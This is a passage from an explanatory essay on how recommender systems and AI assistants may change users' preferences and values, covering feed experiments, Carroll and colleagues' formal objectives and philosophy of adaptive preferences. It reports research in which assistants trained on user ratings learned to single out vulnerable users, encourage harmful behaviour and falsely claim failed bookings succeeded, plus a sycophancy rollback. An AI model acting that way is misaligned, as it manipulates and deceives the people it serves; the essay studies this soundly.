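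The method has not been tested on real users, whose preferences probably change in more complicated ways. It also penalises good changes. If a recommender introduces someone to jazz and she comes to love it, her preferences have moved away from her initial ones, and perhaps from those that random recommendations would have produced. Carroll and colleagues accept this for the sake of caution. Random recommendations are a poor stand-in for having no recommender, since people without one would still hear about things from friends and newspapers.

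### What field experiments have found

The simulations assume that recommendations change people. Several large experiments have tested this with political opinions.

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some users' normal Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, which Guess's team published in 2023. The users with chronological feeds saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

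Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that looked like YouTube. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. These were either split evenly between the two sides or usually weighted three to one towards the side the last video took. The fourth experiment tested sequences of increasingly extreme videos. The recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. People watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

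Gauthier and colleagues did find an effect on X. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Users could already choose between the two feeds before the experiment, so the researchers could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

| | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| People who used the other feed before | 1,206 | 3,759 |
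| Giving priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points (not significant) |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points (not significant) |
| Not having a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points (not significant) |

The group sizes include people assigned to stay on their old feed, and the other rows compare those who switched with those who stayed. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

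The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off may come from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. Afterwards, the chronological feeds of people who had been given the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not. People who switch the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to. This would also explain why Guess's team found no effect, since their participants had used the algorithm before the experiment began. But Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently from those who had not.

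Other experiments changed the ranking itself. In one cited by Gauthier and colleagues, a browser extension moved hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds, and this affected how they felt about the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems on 9,386 social media users recruited in 2024, and reports a statistically significant reduction in polarisation. So finding no effect from a chronological feed is weak evidence that ranking has no influence.

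### Engagement and what people say they want

A feed can reflect people's values poorly even if it doesn't change their opinions. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected posts from the Twitter feeds of 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they took the ten posts that the platform's engagement-based algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked whether the user wanted to see posts like each one.

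The algorithm chose posts that were angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and these posts made users feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. When the researchers assembled a feed from the posts users said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the user's existing views.

People may also engage with a post because they object to it. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* finds that X's algorithm amplifies content that conflicts with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. The paper suggests that Democrats reply to such posts to argue with them, and that the algorithm responds to the replies by showing them more posts of this kind. The study did not test this explanation causally.

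Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem of timing, though it seems better than counting their clicks. Everyone in the study by Milli and colleagues already used Twitter at least a few times a week, so the feed may have influenced their preferences before they stated them.

### What a small effect rules out

A short experiment can miss a slow change. Suppose a feed moves an attitude by 0.005 standard deviations a week. After seven weeks the effect would be 0.035 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 12,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect kept adding up for five years, it would reach 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large.

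But the effect might not keep adding up. If each week added 0.005 standard deviations but people lost 5% of the accumulated effect, because they forgot what they had read or heard other views, the total would never exceed 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1 standard deviations. After seven weeks it would be 0.030, almost the same as the 0.035 without any fading. No seven-week experiment of a realistic size could distinguish a feed that eventually transforms people's attitudes from one that barely affects them. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the YouTube study, acknowledges that there are practical limits to the effects academic experiments can detect.

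In the X experiment, views on current issues shifted but party identity did not. The University of St.Gallen suggests this is because deeper identities may take much longer to change. Like party identity, a person's idea of what a friend is, which she has had since childhood, may change more slowly than her views on current issues.

The experiments make it hard to believe the stronger claim that a few slanted videos radicalise the average viewer, since Liu and colleagues tested recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own. The claim that harm builds up slowly needs evidence that the effects accumulate instead of fading. The results for X suggest they could accumulate through follows, because people keep seeing posts from the accounts they follow. An assistant's saved memories of a user, or her habit of asking it first, could have a similar effect.

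Average effects can also hide large changes in a few people. If 2% of users moved by one standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average change would be only 0.02 standard deviations.

### Training assistants on their users' ratings

An assistant could learn to treat such a minority differently from everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by a language model, and retrained the assistant on them. They used four situations in which they expected the ratings to be a bad guide to how the assistant should behave, such as a user who wants encouragement to take drugs or a flight booking that fails without the user seeing the error.

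The assistant started as a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3, and at first it behaved almost entirely well in most of the situations. Within a few rounds, it began to encourage harmful behaviour and to say that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

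The remedies only partly worked. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the assistant's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the assistant lying about bookings, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

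These were small models, and the simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that the design of the users matters less than it seems, because the assistant can learn to target such users even when they are a small minority. They don't show how many real users would rate bad behaviour highly.

Later evidence made the basic concern more credible. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and the company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues also found that real users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations likely to distort their beliefs. Neither case shows the seemingly deliberate targeting that Williams and colleagues found in simulation.

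### When the system also supplies the reasons

A recommender mostly selects things other people have made, whereas an assistant writes its own replies, which can include the words and reasons a user later uses to judge it. Suppose a user asks whether she is neglecting her friends, and the assistant answers that friendship is really about feeling heard. If she accepts this, she has a new reason to value her friends who listen and to think well of the assistant.

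The method of Carroll and colleagues can misclassify a category shift as a change in preferences. In their model, an item is worth u·x to a user, where her preferences u can change but the features x are fixed. Suppose she gives companionship a weight of 10 and counts an evening with the assistant as 0.2 of an evening of companionship, so the evening with the assistant is worth 2 to her. Its worth rises to 4 if her weight for companionship doubles to 20, which is a changed preference, or if she begins to count the evening as 0.4, which may be a category shift. Her use of the assistant could rise by the same amount in either case, and both would be classified as changes in preferences under a model with fixed features.

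Knowing whether she also wants more evenings with people would help tell the two apart, but a company that sees only her conversations with its assistant would not know this.

The natural shift is also harder to define for an assistant. Random recommendations still show people real videos, but nobody would keep talking to an assistant that gave random replies. A developer could use a neutral assistant as the comparison, but it would also have to describe friendship in some way whenever a user asked about it.

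## Comparing earlier and later values as formal objectives

Carroll's penalty for recommender systems judged each item partly by what the user wanted at the start and partly by what she would have wanted after random recommendations. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight such standards, using a model in which the AI can change the person it is meant to serve, and find a serious flaw in each.

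### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe sequential choice with a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the AI receives a reward, calculated by a function that stays the same throughout. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward on average.

Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, with five parts:

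- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the cognitive states the person could be in
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T, a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ

A cognitive state θ includes anything in a person that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The paper doesn't discuss categories, but its definition can include them. If a user begins to count an hour with an assistant as half an hour with a friend, her θ changes, and so does the value she puts on the same evening.

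This definition is so broad that the model cannot distinguish between a changed category, a changed preference and a new belief. Carroll and colleagues would prefer not to treat a new belief as a change in reward. But they define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her at that moment, and current methods do not separate these kinds of change. Finding out which one occurred still requires something like a sorting task.

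Each reward function can also evaluate events that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a man who is sober at six can object to the drinks he will enjoy at midnight. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under the reward functions of all the cognitive states the person could reach. The developer then has to decide which reward function to use to evaluate each step.

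Adding the cognitive state to the state of the world and going back to an ordinary MDP doesn't avoid this decision. Carroll and colleagues prove that such a conversion is always possible once somebody has chosen how to score a whole course of events, but the conversion doesn't help anyone make that choice.

Influence, in this model, is a difference from a no-assistant baseline. The baseline is a policy of inaction, under which the person's cognitive state develops as it would have done anyway. A policy influences her if

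P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … under the policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … under inaction)

An objective creates an incentive to influence the user if every policy that is best by that objective influences her, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, if the most useful assistant also loosens people's idea of friendship, an objective that rewards only usefulness creates an incentive to loosen it.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

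In the paper's main example, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender can show him conspiracy videos, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. An appendix gives the full rewards for a case that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical to Bob's.

| | The AI does nothing | The AI shows the videos |
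|---|---|---|
| Value to natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Value to influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him the videos, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob wants it to always show them, so no policy is best for both.

Real-time reward scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step. Over three steps, showing the videos every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 30. The best policy therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Over two steps, the videos would earn 0 and doing nothing would earn 20, so the AI would do nothing.

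Initial reward scores every step by the values Bob holds at the start. If he starts in his natural state, three rounds of videos score −300 and three of inaction score 30, so the AI does nothing. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the videos score 300 and inaction −300, so the AI shows him the videos and he remains a conspiracy theorist. Even if he returned to his natural state, the AI would keep showing him videos he no longer wanted, and they would change him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not end it, because he will ask for more videos as long as he remains a conspiracy theorist.

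Under final reward, every step is evaluated by the values Bob has at the end. After a single step of videos, Bob values that step at 100, while after a single step of inaction, he values that step at 10. Influence therefore gives a higher reward immediately, without the early loss it causes under real-time reward.

A defender of real-time reward could accept the result about Bob. If the numbers are right, influenced Bob gains more than natural Bob loses, so perhaps the AI should change him. This assumes that both Bobs use the same scale. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in her original state values inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once the AI has influenced her, she values them at 25 and 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. But over three steps, inaction earns only 15, while influencing her twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Because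 real-time reward adds these values as if they were on the same scale, it favours a policy that she would reject both before and after being influenced. By this measure, an assistant that only taught its users to give higher ratings would appear to have improved their lives.

### The same numbers with a different story

In the appendix case with these rewards, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she values nudges at 100, even for times when she will be tired and won't want them.

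Many people who think the recommender should leave Bob alone will think the trainer should nudge Diana. No rule that uses only the structure of the model can give both answers, because the two cases have the same states, actions, transitions and rewards. A developer could add the missing facts, such as whether the videos are true, but she would first have to decide which facts matter. A general-purpose assistant will encounter both kinds of case.

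### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can still give an assistant a reason to change a person, even though changing her doesn't change the standard. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, although his assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and value each step of it at −10.

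Derek's initial values imply that the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. He changes his mind about poetry because he gets what he wanted, although nothing in the objective rewards that change. After 50 steps as a poet, he would be at −500 by the values he holds at that point, and one can construct cases where the result is arbitrarily bad.

A category could change in the same way. Suppose a user asks an assistant to help her make as many friends as possible. It helps her make so many that, after a year of parties, she counts people as friends only if she has known them for at least ten years. Judged by her initial category, the assistant has been very successful and should keep introducing her to people.

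### Eight objectives

In the table, R(t; θ) is the value the person in cognitive state θ gives step t, and the sums run over all steps. θₜ is her state at step t, θ₀ is her state at the start, and θ_end is her state at the end. P₀ is the probability of a cognitive state if the AI does nothing. Except in the last row, the best policy maximizes the formula's expected value.

| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
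|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Changing her can pay if she then gives higher values |
| Final reward | Σ R(t; θ_end) | People judge best in hindsight | Her earlier selves have no say, so influence is easiest to justify |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t; θ₀) | The AI should gain nothing by changing the standard | It can lock her in, change her anyway, or make her later self miserable |
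| Natural shifts reward | Σ Σ P₀(θₜ = θ) R(t; θ), with the inner sum over all θ | People develop without the AI, and this avoids locking them in | It gives up on helping her develop better than she would alone, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ), using only policies that leave the course of her cognitive states as it would be under inaction | It rules out influence altogether | It rules out good influence too, and may leave only inaction |
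| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) for the current step only | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to change her | One step can be enough to change her, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(t; θ_chosen) | One cognitive state may be the right one to judge by | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still move her away from it |
| ParetoUD | No worse than inaction by any reachable θ, and not improvable for one θ without loss to another | The AI should harm none of her possible selves | Often only inaction qualifies |

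ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reachable reward function. Such a policy is also Pareto-efficient if no other unambiguously desirable policy scores higher under one of these reward functions and at least as high under all the others.

The next table shows what the best policies do in three of the paper's cases. Bob starts in his natural state. In the third case, a recommender can offer a reader ordinary news, which counts as inaction, or clickbait. She enjoys the clickbait at first, but it makes her lose faith in the recommendations.

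| Objective | Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Shows the videos | Leaves him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Shows the videos | Encourages him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Does nothing | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Does nothing | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Does nothing | Leaves him alone | News |
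| Myopic | Does nothing | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on the state chosen | Depends on the state chosen | Depends on the state chosen |
| ParetoUD | Does nothing | Leaves him alone | News |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD do well here only because inaction happens to be a good choice in all three cases. Both would also lead to inaction in Diana's case, leaving her on her couch.

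ParetoUD can allow influence when all of a person's possible selves welcome it. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. Each possible future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to argue for either career, but it doesn't determine which one the AI should choose.

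Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, so that in practice applying the criterion would often mean doing nothing. The practical worry is reasonable, but inaction doesn't always satisfy ParetoUD. It is always unambiguously desirable, because it can't be worse than itself, but it isn't always Pareto efficient, and in Taylor's case it fails the criterion for that reason.

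### Friend-hours under three objectives

The two invented assistants from the beginning fit this model. With no assistant, the user would spend 8 hours a week with people and none with an AI. With A, she spends 6 hours with people and 8 with the AI, and with B, 8 hours with people and 1 with the AI. Only A changes her category of friend, making an hour with the AI count half as much as an hour with people.

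| | Friend-hours by her old category | Friend-hours by her new category |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 6 | 10 |
| Assistant B | 8 | 8.5 |
| No assistant | 8 | 8 |

Under initial reward her old category decides, and B beats A by 8 hours to 6.

Under final reward, each assistant's score depends on the category she ends up with, which in turn depends on the assistant she used. A leaves her with the new category and scores 10, while B leaves her with the old one and scores 8, so A wins. If A had no effect on her category, it would score 6 and lose. If her category were going to change whichever assistant she used, A would win by 10 to 8.5, but not because it had changed the standard.

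ParetoUD requires an assistant to do at least as well as no assistant by both categories. A fails because it scores 6 where having no assistant scores 8. B passes because it scores 8 and 8.5, while having no assistant scores 8 and 8. B also beats having no assistant, since it does better by one category and no worse by the other.

Initial reward and ParetoUD both select B only because B takes no time away from people. If B reduced the user's time with people by six minutes a week, it would score 7.9 by her old category. Initial reward would still rank it above A, but ParetoUD would rule out both assistants, even though B would still be an improvement by her new category.

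ParetoUD's result also depends on which evaluations are reachable. The more ways an AI has of changing people, the more evaluations there are that can each rule out an assistant. Suppose some assistant could disappoint the user so badly that she came to count each hour with an AI as half an hour lost. By that standard B scores 7.5 against 8 for no assistant, so ParetoUD rejects B, even though B would never have changed her in this way.

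### How far ahead the AI plans

An obvious way to prevent unwanted influence is to stop the AI from planning far ahead. Carroll and colleagues find that the horizon, the number of steps over which an AI maximises reward, has three separate effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty conversations to change what someone counts as a friend, an assistant can't learn this strategy from training that covers only five conversations.

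A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile, as it does for Bob at the third step. Suppose Assistant A takes ten weeks to change the user's category. A earns 2 hours a week less real-time reward than B during those weeks and 2 hours a week more afterwards. Their totals are equal at week 20, and A's is higher over any longer period. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a simplified model with two cognitive states, no chance events and no return to the original state. If the average reward after influence is higher than the best average without it, real-time reward creates an incentive to influence the person once the horizon is long enough.

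Finally, a longer horizon can reveal the downsides of influence. Clickbait is the best choice for a recommender that plans one step ahead because it earns the most immediate reward, but it is a bad choice over a longer horizon because readers who stop trusting the recommendations give lower rewards later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

All three effects can apply to the same influence. In one constructed example, inaction earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7, falling by 1 each step. Influence earns more than inaction only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Over 6 steps, influence earns a total of 10 and inaction earns 6, while over 16 steps the totals are 15 and 16. A developer who lengthened the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence, and lengthening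 it again to 20 would remove that incentive.

It may also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watching time for the session. Its predictions include that video's effects on everything the user watches next, even though it appears to plan one step at a time. Carroll and colleagues show that if the company keeps retraining the prediction model on new data, and its predictions become accurate enough, the recommender will end up with the same policy as one that plans for the whole session. An assistant that picked each reply by the predicted chance that the user would still subscribe in a year could have a one-year horizon.

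### Which objective current training resembles

Developers rarely choose between these objectives explicitly, but Carroll and colleagues argue that developers' training methods come close to one or another, depending on when the people who supply the data make their judgements. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over a session is close to optimising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. If a developer first learns what a user wants and then trains an assistant on long simulated conversations to provide it, the training is close to optimising initial reward.

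The usual method for assistants, in which raters compare finished replies, is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as a step. If each piece of text is a step, the method resembles final reward, because raters judge the whole reply after it has influenced them. The assistant can then gain by flattering them or hiding problems while they read. If each reply is a step, the method is closest to myopic reward, because it scores only the next reply.

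The comparisons make the simplifying assumptions that the AI's information reveals the cognitive state of the person giving feedback, that people in the same cognitive state change in the same way when the same things happen to them, and that training covers the situations and cognitive states the AI will meet in use. Where these assumptions fail, the AI learns a mixture of judgements made by different people at different times. Carroll and colleagues compare this to privileged reward with an arbitrary judge. They plausibly expect it to create incentives to influence people too, but don't prove that it does.

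Who gives the feedback matters more for a user's categories. Paid raters usually judge conversations they had no part in. Training on their choices can reward an assistant for swaying a rater over a few minutes, but it doesn't directly reward the assistant for changing, over a year, what a user counts as a friend. Ratings from a product's own users fit the model much better. Williams and colleagues trained an assistant on simulated ratings of this kind, and it learned to single out the users who would reward harmful encouragement.

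### Is there a better objective?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off. They can insist on unambiguous improvement, which will often mean doing nothing, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. The paper's examples are small and were built to expose problems. They show that each of the eight objectives can go wrong, but not how often it would with real users, or that every possible objective must fail. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows all of a person's reward functions and how they change. They reasonably argue that this makes the result stronger, since the difficulty remains even with perfect information. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

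Another limitation is that people in the model can't directly evaluate how they change. A user may be happy for her idea of friendship to widen through experience but not through flattery. The reward functions score the AI's actions and their results, so they can reflect that preference only indirectly.

Kanwal and Tran try to build such wishes in. They propose that an AI should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values. If D measures the conflict at step t, a policy is admissible only if

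Σ γᵗ D(t) ≤ ε

where γ sets how much later conflict counts and ε is the most conflict the designers will accept. Another limit requires that she should not reject the whole course of events when she looks back from her final state.

Unlike a DR-MDP, their model also represents beliefs and preferences separately, but it has no obvious place for categories. The proposal is a sketch, and designers would have to choose ε and the other limits themselves. The test of looking back has the same weakness as final reward. If an assistant has changed a user's idea of friendship, she will probably approve of the year she spent with it, so the other limits would have to prevent the change.

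### Compared with what?

The definition of influence and three of the eight objectives depend on knowing what would happen if the AI did nothing. Researchers who try to stop AI agents from causing side effects also have to choose a baseline for comparison. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes three: the world as it was when the agent started, as it would be if the agent had never acted, and as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

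Different baselines can give very different estimates of an assistant's influence. In the invented trial, the users' boundary for "friend" ended 8 points from where it started but only 6 points from where it would have been without the assistant. The assistant's last reply probably moved the boundary by almost nothing compared with staying silent.

Each baseline would also reward different behaviour.

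- **The starting state.** An agent has a reason to force the world back to how it was, as *Low impact agency* (2023) points out. An assistant would gain by resisting even the 2 points of change that came from elsewhere in people's lives.
- **Never having acted.** According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), an agent may try to undo the results of its own work. An assistant might try to talk users out of a wider idea of friendship that they had come to value. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that the world may move further from this baseline the longer the agent acts.
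- **Skipping the last action.** This removes the reason to undo earlier effects, but it takes for granted every change the assistant has already made.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* also argues that inaction isn't always safe. If a user writes to her assistant in distress at night, no reply is a poor baseline for judging the assistant's reply, because not replying could harm her.

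Social media researchers have compared recommenders with a chronological feed, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform. An assistant might be compared with a rival product, a plainer version of itself, a search engine or no AI.

Once assistants are everywhere, even "no AI" could mean either that one user gives them up while everyone around her keeps using them, or that nobody has them. A trial can now arrange only the first, and that comparison would miss any change in her category caused by other people's assistants.

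Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define, and in those cases they advise particular caution about influence. Kanwal and Tran would limit influence relative to a reference policy that depends on the context, so somebody has to choose that policy.

That choice can change whether ParetoUD accepts an assistant. Suppose that without B, the user would turn to a rival product identical to A. The baseline is then 6 friend-hours by her old category and 10 by her new one. B provides 8 by the old category but only 8.5 by the new one, so ParetoUD now rejects it. It accepts A, which is as good as the baseline. If she would instead spend her evenings watching television and see people for only 5 hours a week, ParetoUD accepts both assistants. It doesn't rank one above the other, because B is better by her old category and A is better by her new one.

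## Deciding which values have authority

The formal objectives rank assistants by a user's old category of friend or by her new one, but someone still has to decide which ranking counts. Philosophers debated versions of this choice long before AI assistants existed. Some give authority to what a person valued before a change, some to what she values after it, and others look at how the change came about.

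### Changed values and unsteady answers

The choice arises only if her values have really changed. People often answer the same moral question differently on different days, even when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often in *Moral Change or Noise?* They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each within about two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

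Of the 1,410 people who took part, the researchers analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, these people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when a comparison involved more trade-offs. If someone departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, her answers on two occasions will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if her values stay the same. If she departs from it 6% of the time, they will differ 11% of the time. A different answer in December than in January is therefore weak evidence that a user's values have changed.

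Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models matched slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). Many participants came to rely on fewer features. An AI should follow their later answers if they had worked out what mattered to them, but not if they had got tired and looked only at the most important features. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers conclude that they also need to know people's reasons.

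The 153 participants who were least steady on both measures seemed to change their feature weights a great deal. This is weaker evidence of changed values than it looks, because the measure adds up all the changes so far and can only rise, and a model fitted to 60 unsteady answers will produce unsteady weights. There is better evidence in the predictions of AI models trained on one session of these people's answers. They usually got worse as more questions went by, whereas constant noise would have made them equally bad throughout. But the participants may also have become more careless, and two weeks of hypothetical choices can't show what a year with an assistant would do.

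### The fox's approval

An assistant may change a user's categories, and she may be happy with the change. The main argument for still judging the assistant by her earlier values is that the assistant may have caused her approval.

In a fable by Aesop, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called this adaptive preference formation and used it to criticise the utilitarian idea that satisfying people's desires is right. If people's preferences adapted without limit, they would be satisfied whatever anyone did. Elster points out that a utilitarian would have to say the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, even though the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. A user whose friends have drifted away, and who has come to think that an assistant is friend enough, may be satisfied in the same way.

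Elster objected to some adaptation but approved of character planning, in which someone recognises the limits on her options and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never found a principled difference between character planning and the adaptation he objected to. Both have causes, so having a cause can't be the difference. Unconscious origins can't make an adapted preference bad, because most preferences, such as a wish for food, form unconsciously. Higher-order preferences, a person's preferences about what to prefer, can also shape the kind of adaptation Elster rejected. A wife whose upbringing taught her to want only obedient desires may therefore suppress her dislike of washing the dishes, and this hardly makes her more autonomous.

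Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, where the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. The fox could hardly keep believing that the grapes are sour after admitting why he believed it. This suggests testing an assistant's user by telling her that the company trained the assistant on ratings that rewarded warmth, and that she saw fewer people as she used it more. If she then gives up her new idea of friendship, her earlier approval of it should count for little. Keeping it would be only modest evidence in its favour, because people are good at finding new reasons for what they already think.

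This argument also threatens her earlier values. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, points out that nearly all preferences respond to circumstances, and that many adapt to what is available. He discusses a teenager who wants to be a composer, learns that she has more talent for philosophy and comes to prefer philosophy. Few people would object to that. The user's old conviction that friends must be human may have adapted too, since until recently nothing else could hold a conversation with her. If adaptation alone disqualified a preference, it would rule out both her old category of friend and her new one.

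So a defender of earlier values needs a way to tell bad adaptation from the ordinary kind. The philosopher David Enoch proposes that preferences are not autonomous if injustice shaped them. Pettigrew replies with the case of a gay man in a violently homophobic society who prefers to solve his problems alone. He can't end the violence alone, so he reluctantly joins an activist group, and over the years he comes to value working with them for its own sake. Injustice shaped this preference, but it still seems his own.

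Pettigrew also thinks Enoch's proposal may be circular. A society might give people exactly the preferences it then satisfies. Whether that society is oppressive depends partly on whether those preferences are the bad kind, but on Enoch's account, whether they are the bad kind depends on whether the society is oppressive. An assistant that led people to want whatever it offered would raise the same problem.

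Asking the user whether she is glad to have changed doesn't settle which of her values should judge the change. Pettigrew imagines a gay man in a strict religious community who comes to prefer relationships with women, then to prefer being someone who prefers them, and so on. His preferences agree at every level because all of them have adapted. Elster's argument therefore shows that a user's approval is poor evidence for an influence that may have produced it, but not that her earlier values are better. Her earlier values do have one clear advantage, since this particular assistant had no part in forming them.

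### What experience teaches

A person's later values have a claim to authority because they draw on more experience. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed judging which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both and accepting what all or almost all of them prefer. Before she uses an assistant, a person knows only human company, so she can't compare it with an assistant's.

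Mill saw how his test could go wrong. He thought that people easily lose the capacity for nobler feelings if they don't use it, and then settle for lesser pleasures because they can no longer enjoy anything else. On his own terms, then, someone who has used an assistant for a year is a competent judge only if she can still enjoy her friends' company. If she has hardly seen a friend for most of that year, she is badly placed to compare the two. A survey of current users also leaves out people who used the product for a year and gave it up, who have experienced both as well. And people can come to want an assistant more while liking it less, as some did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

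L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) makes the earlier self's position look even weaker. Paul argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. In the second case, you can't know beforehand what that life is like. Your friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but they now have a vampire's preferences.

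Paul argues that the usual way of choosing, by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be, doesn't work for transformative choices. She doesn't conclude that the vampires are right, but suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life and its preferences are like. A user could choose an assistant for that reason, but only if somebody had told her that it might change what she counts as a friend. It is doubtful that assistants are transformative in Paul's sense, because you can try one for a week and stop, which you can't do with a child.

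Both arguments conflate two effects of experience, learning facts and changing what matters. Suppose a user counts something as a friend if it scores at least 0.6 on three features.

| Feature | Weight before | Weight after | Does the assistant have it? Her belief before | Her belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listens to her | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Remembers what she says | 0.2 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
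| Sometimes needs her | 0.5 | 0.2 | No | No |

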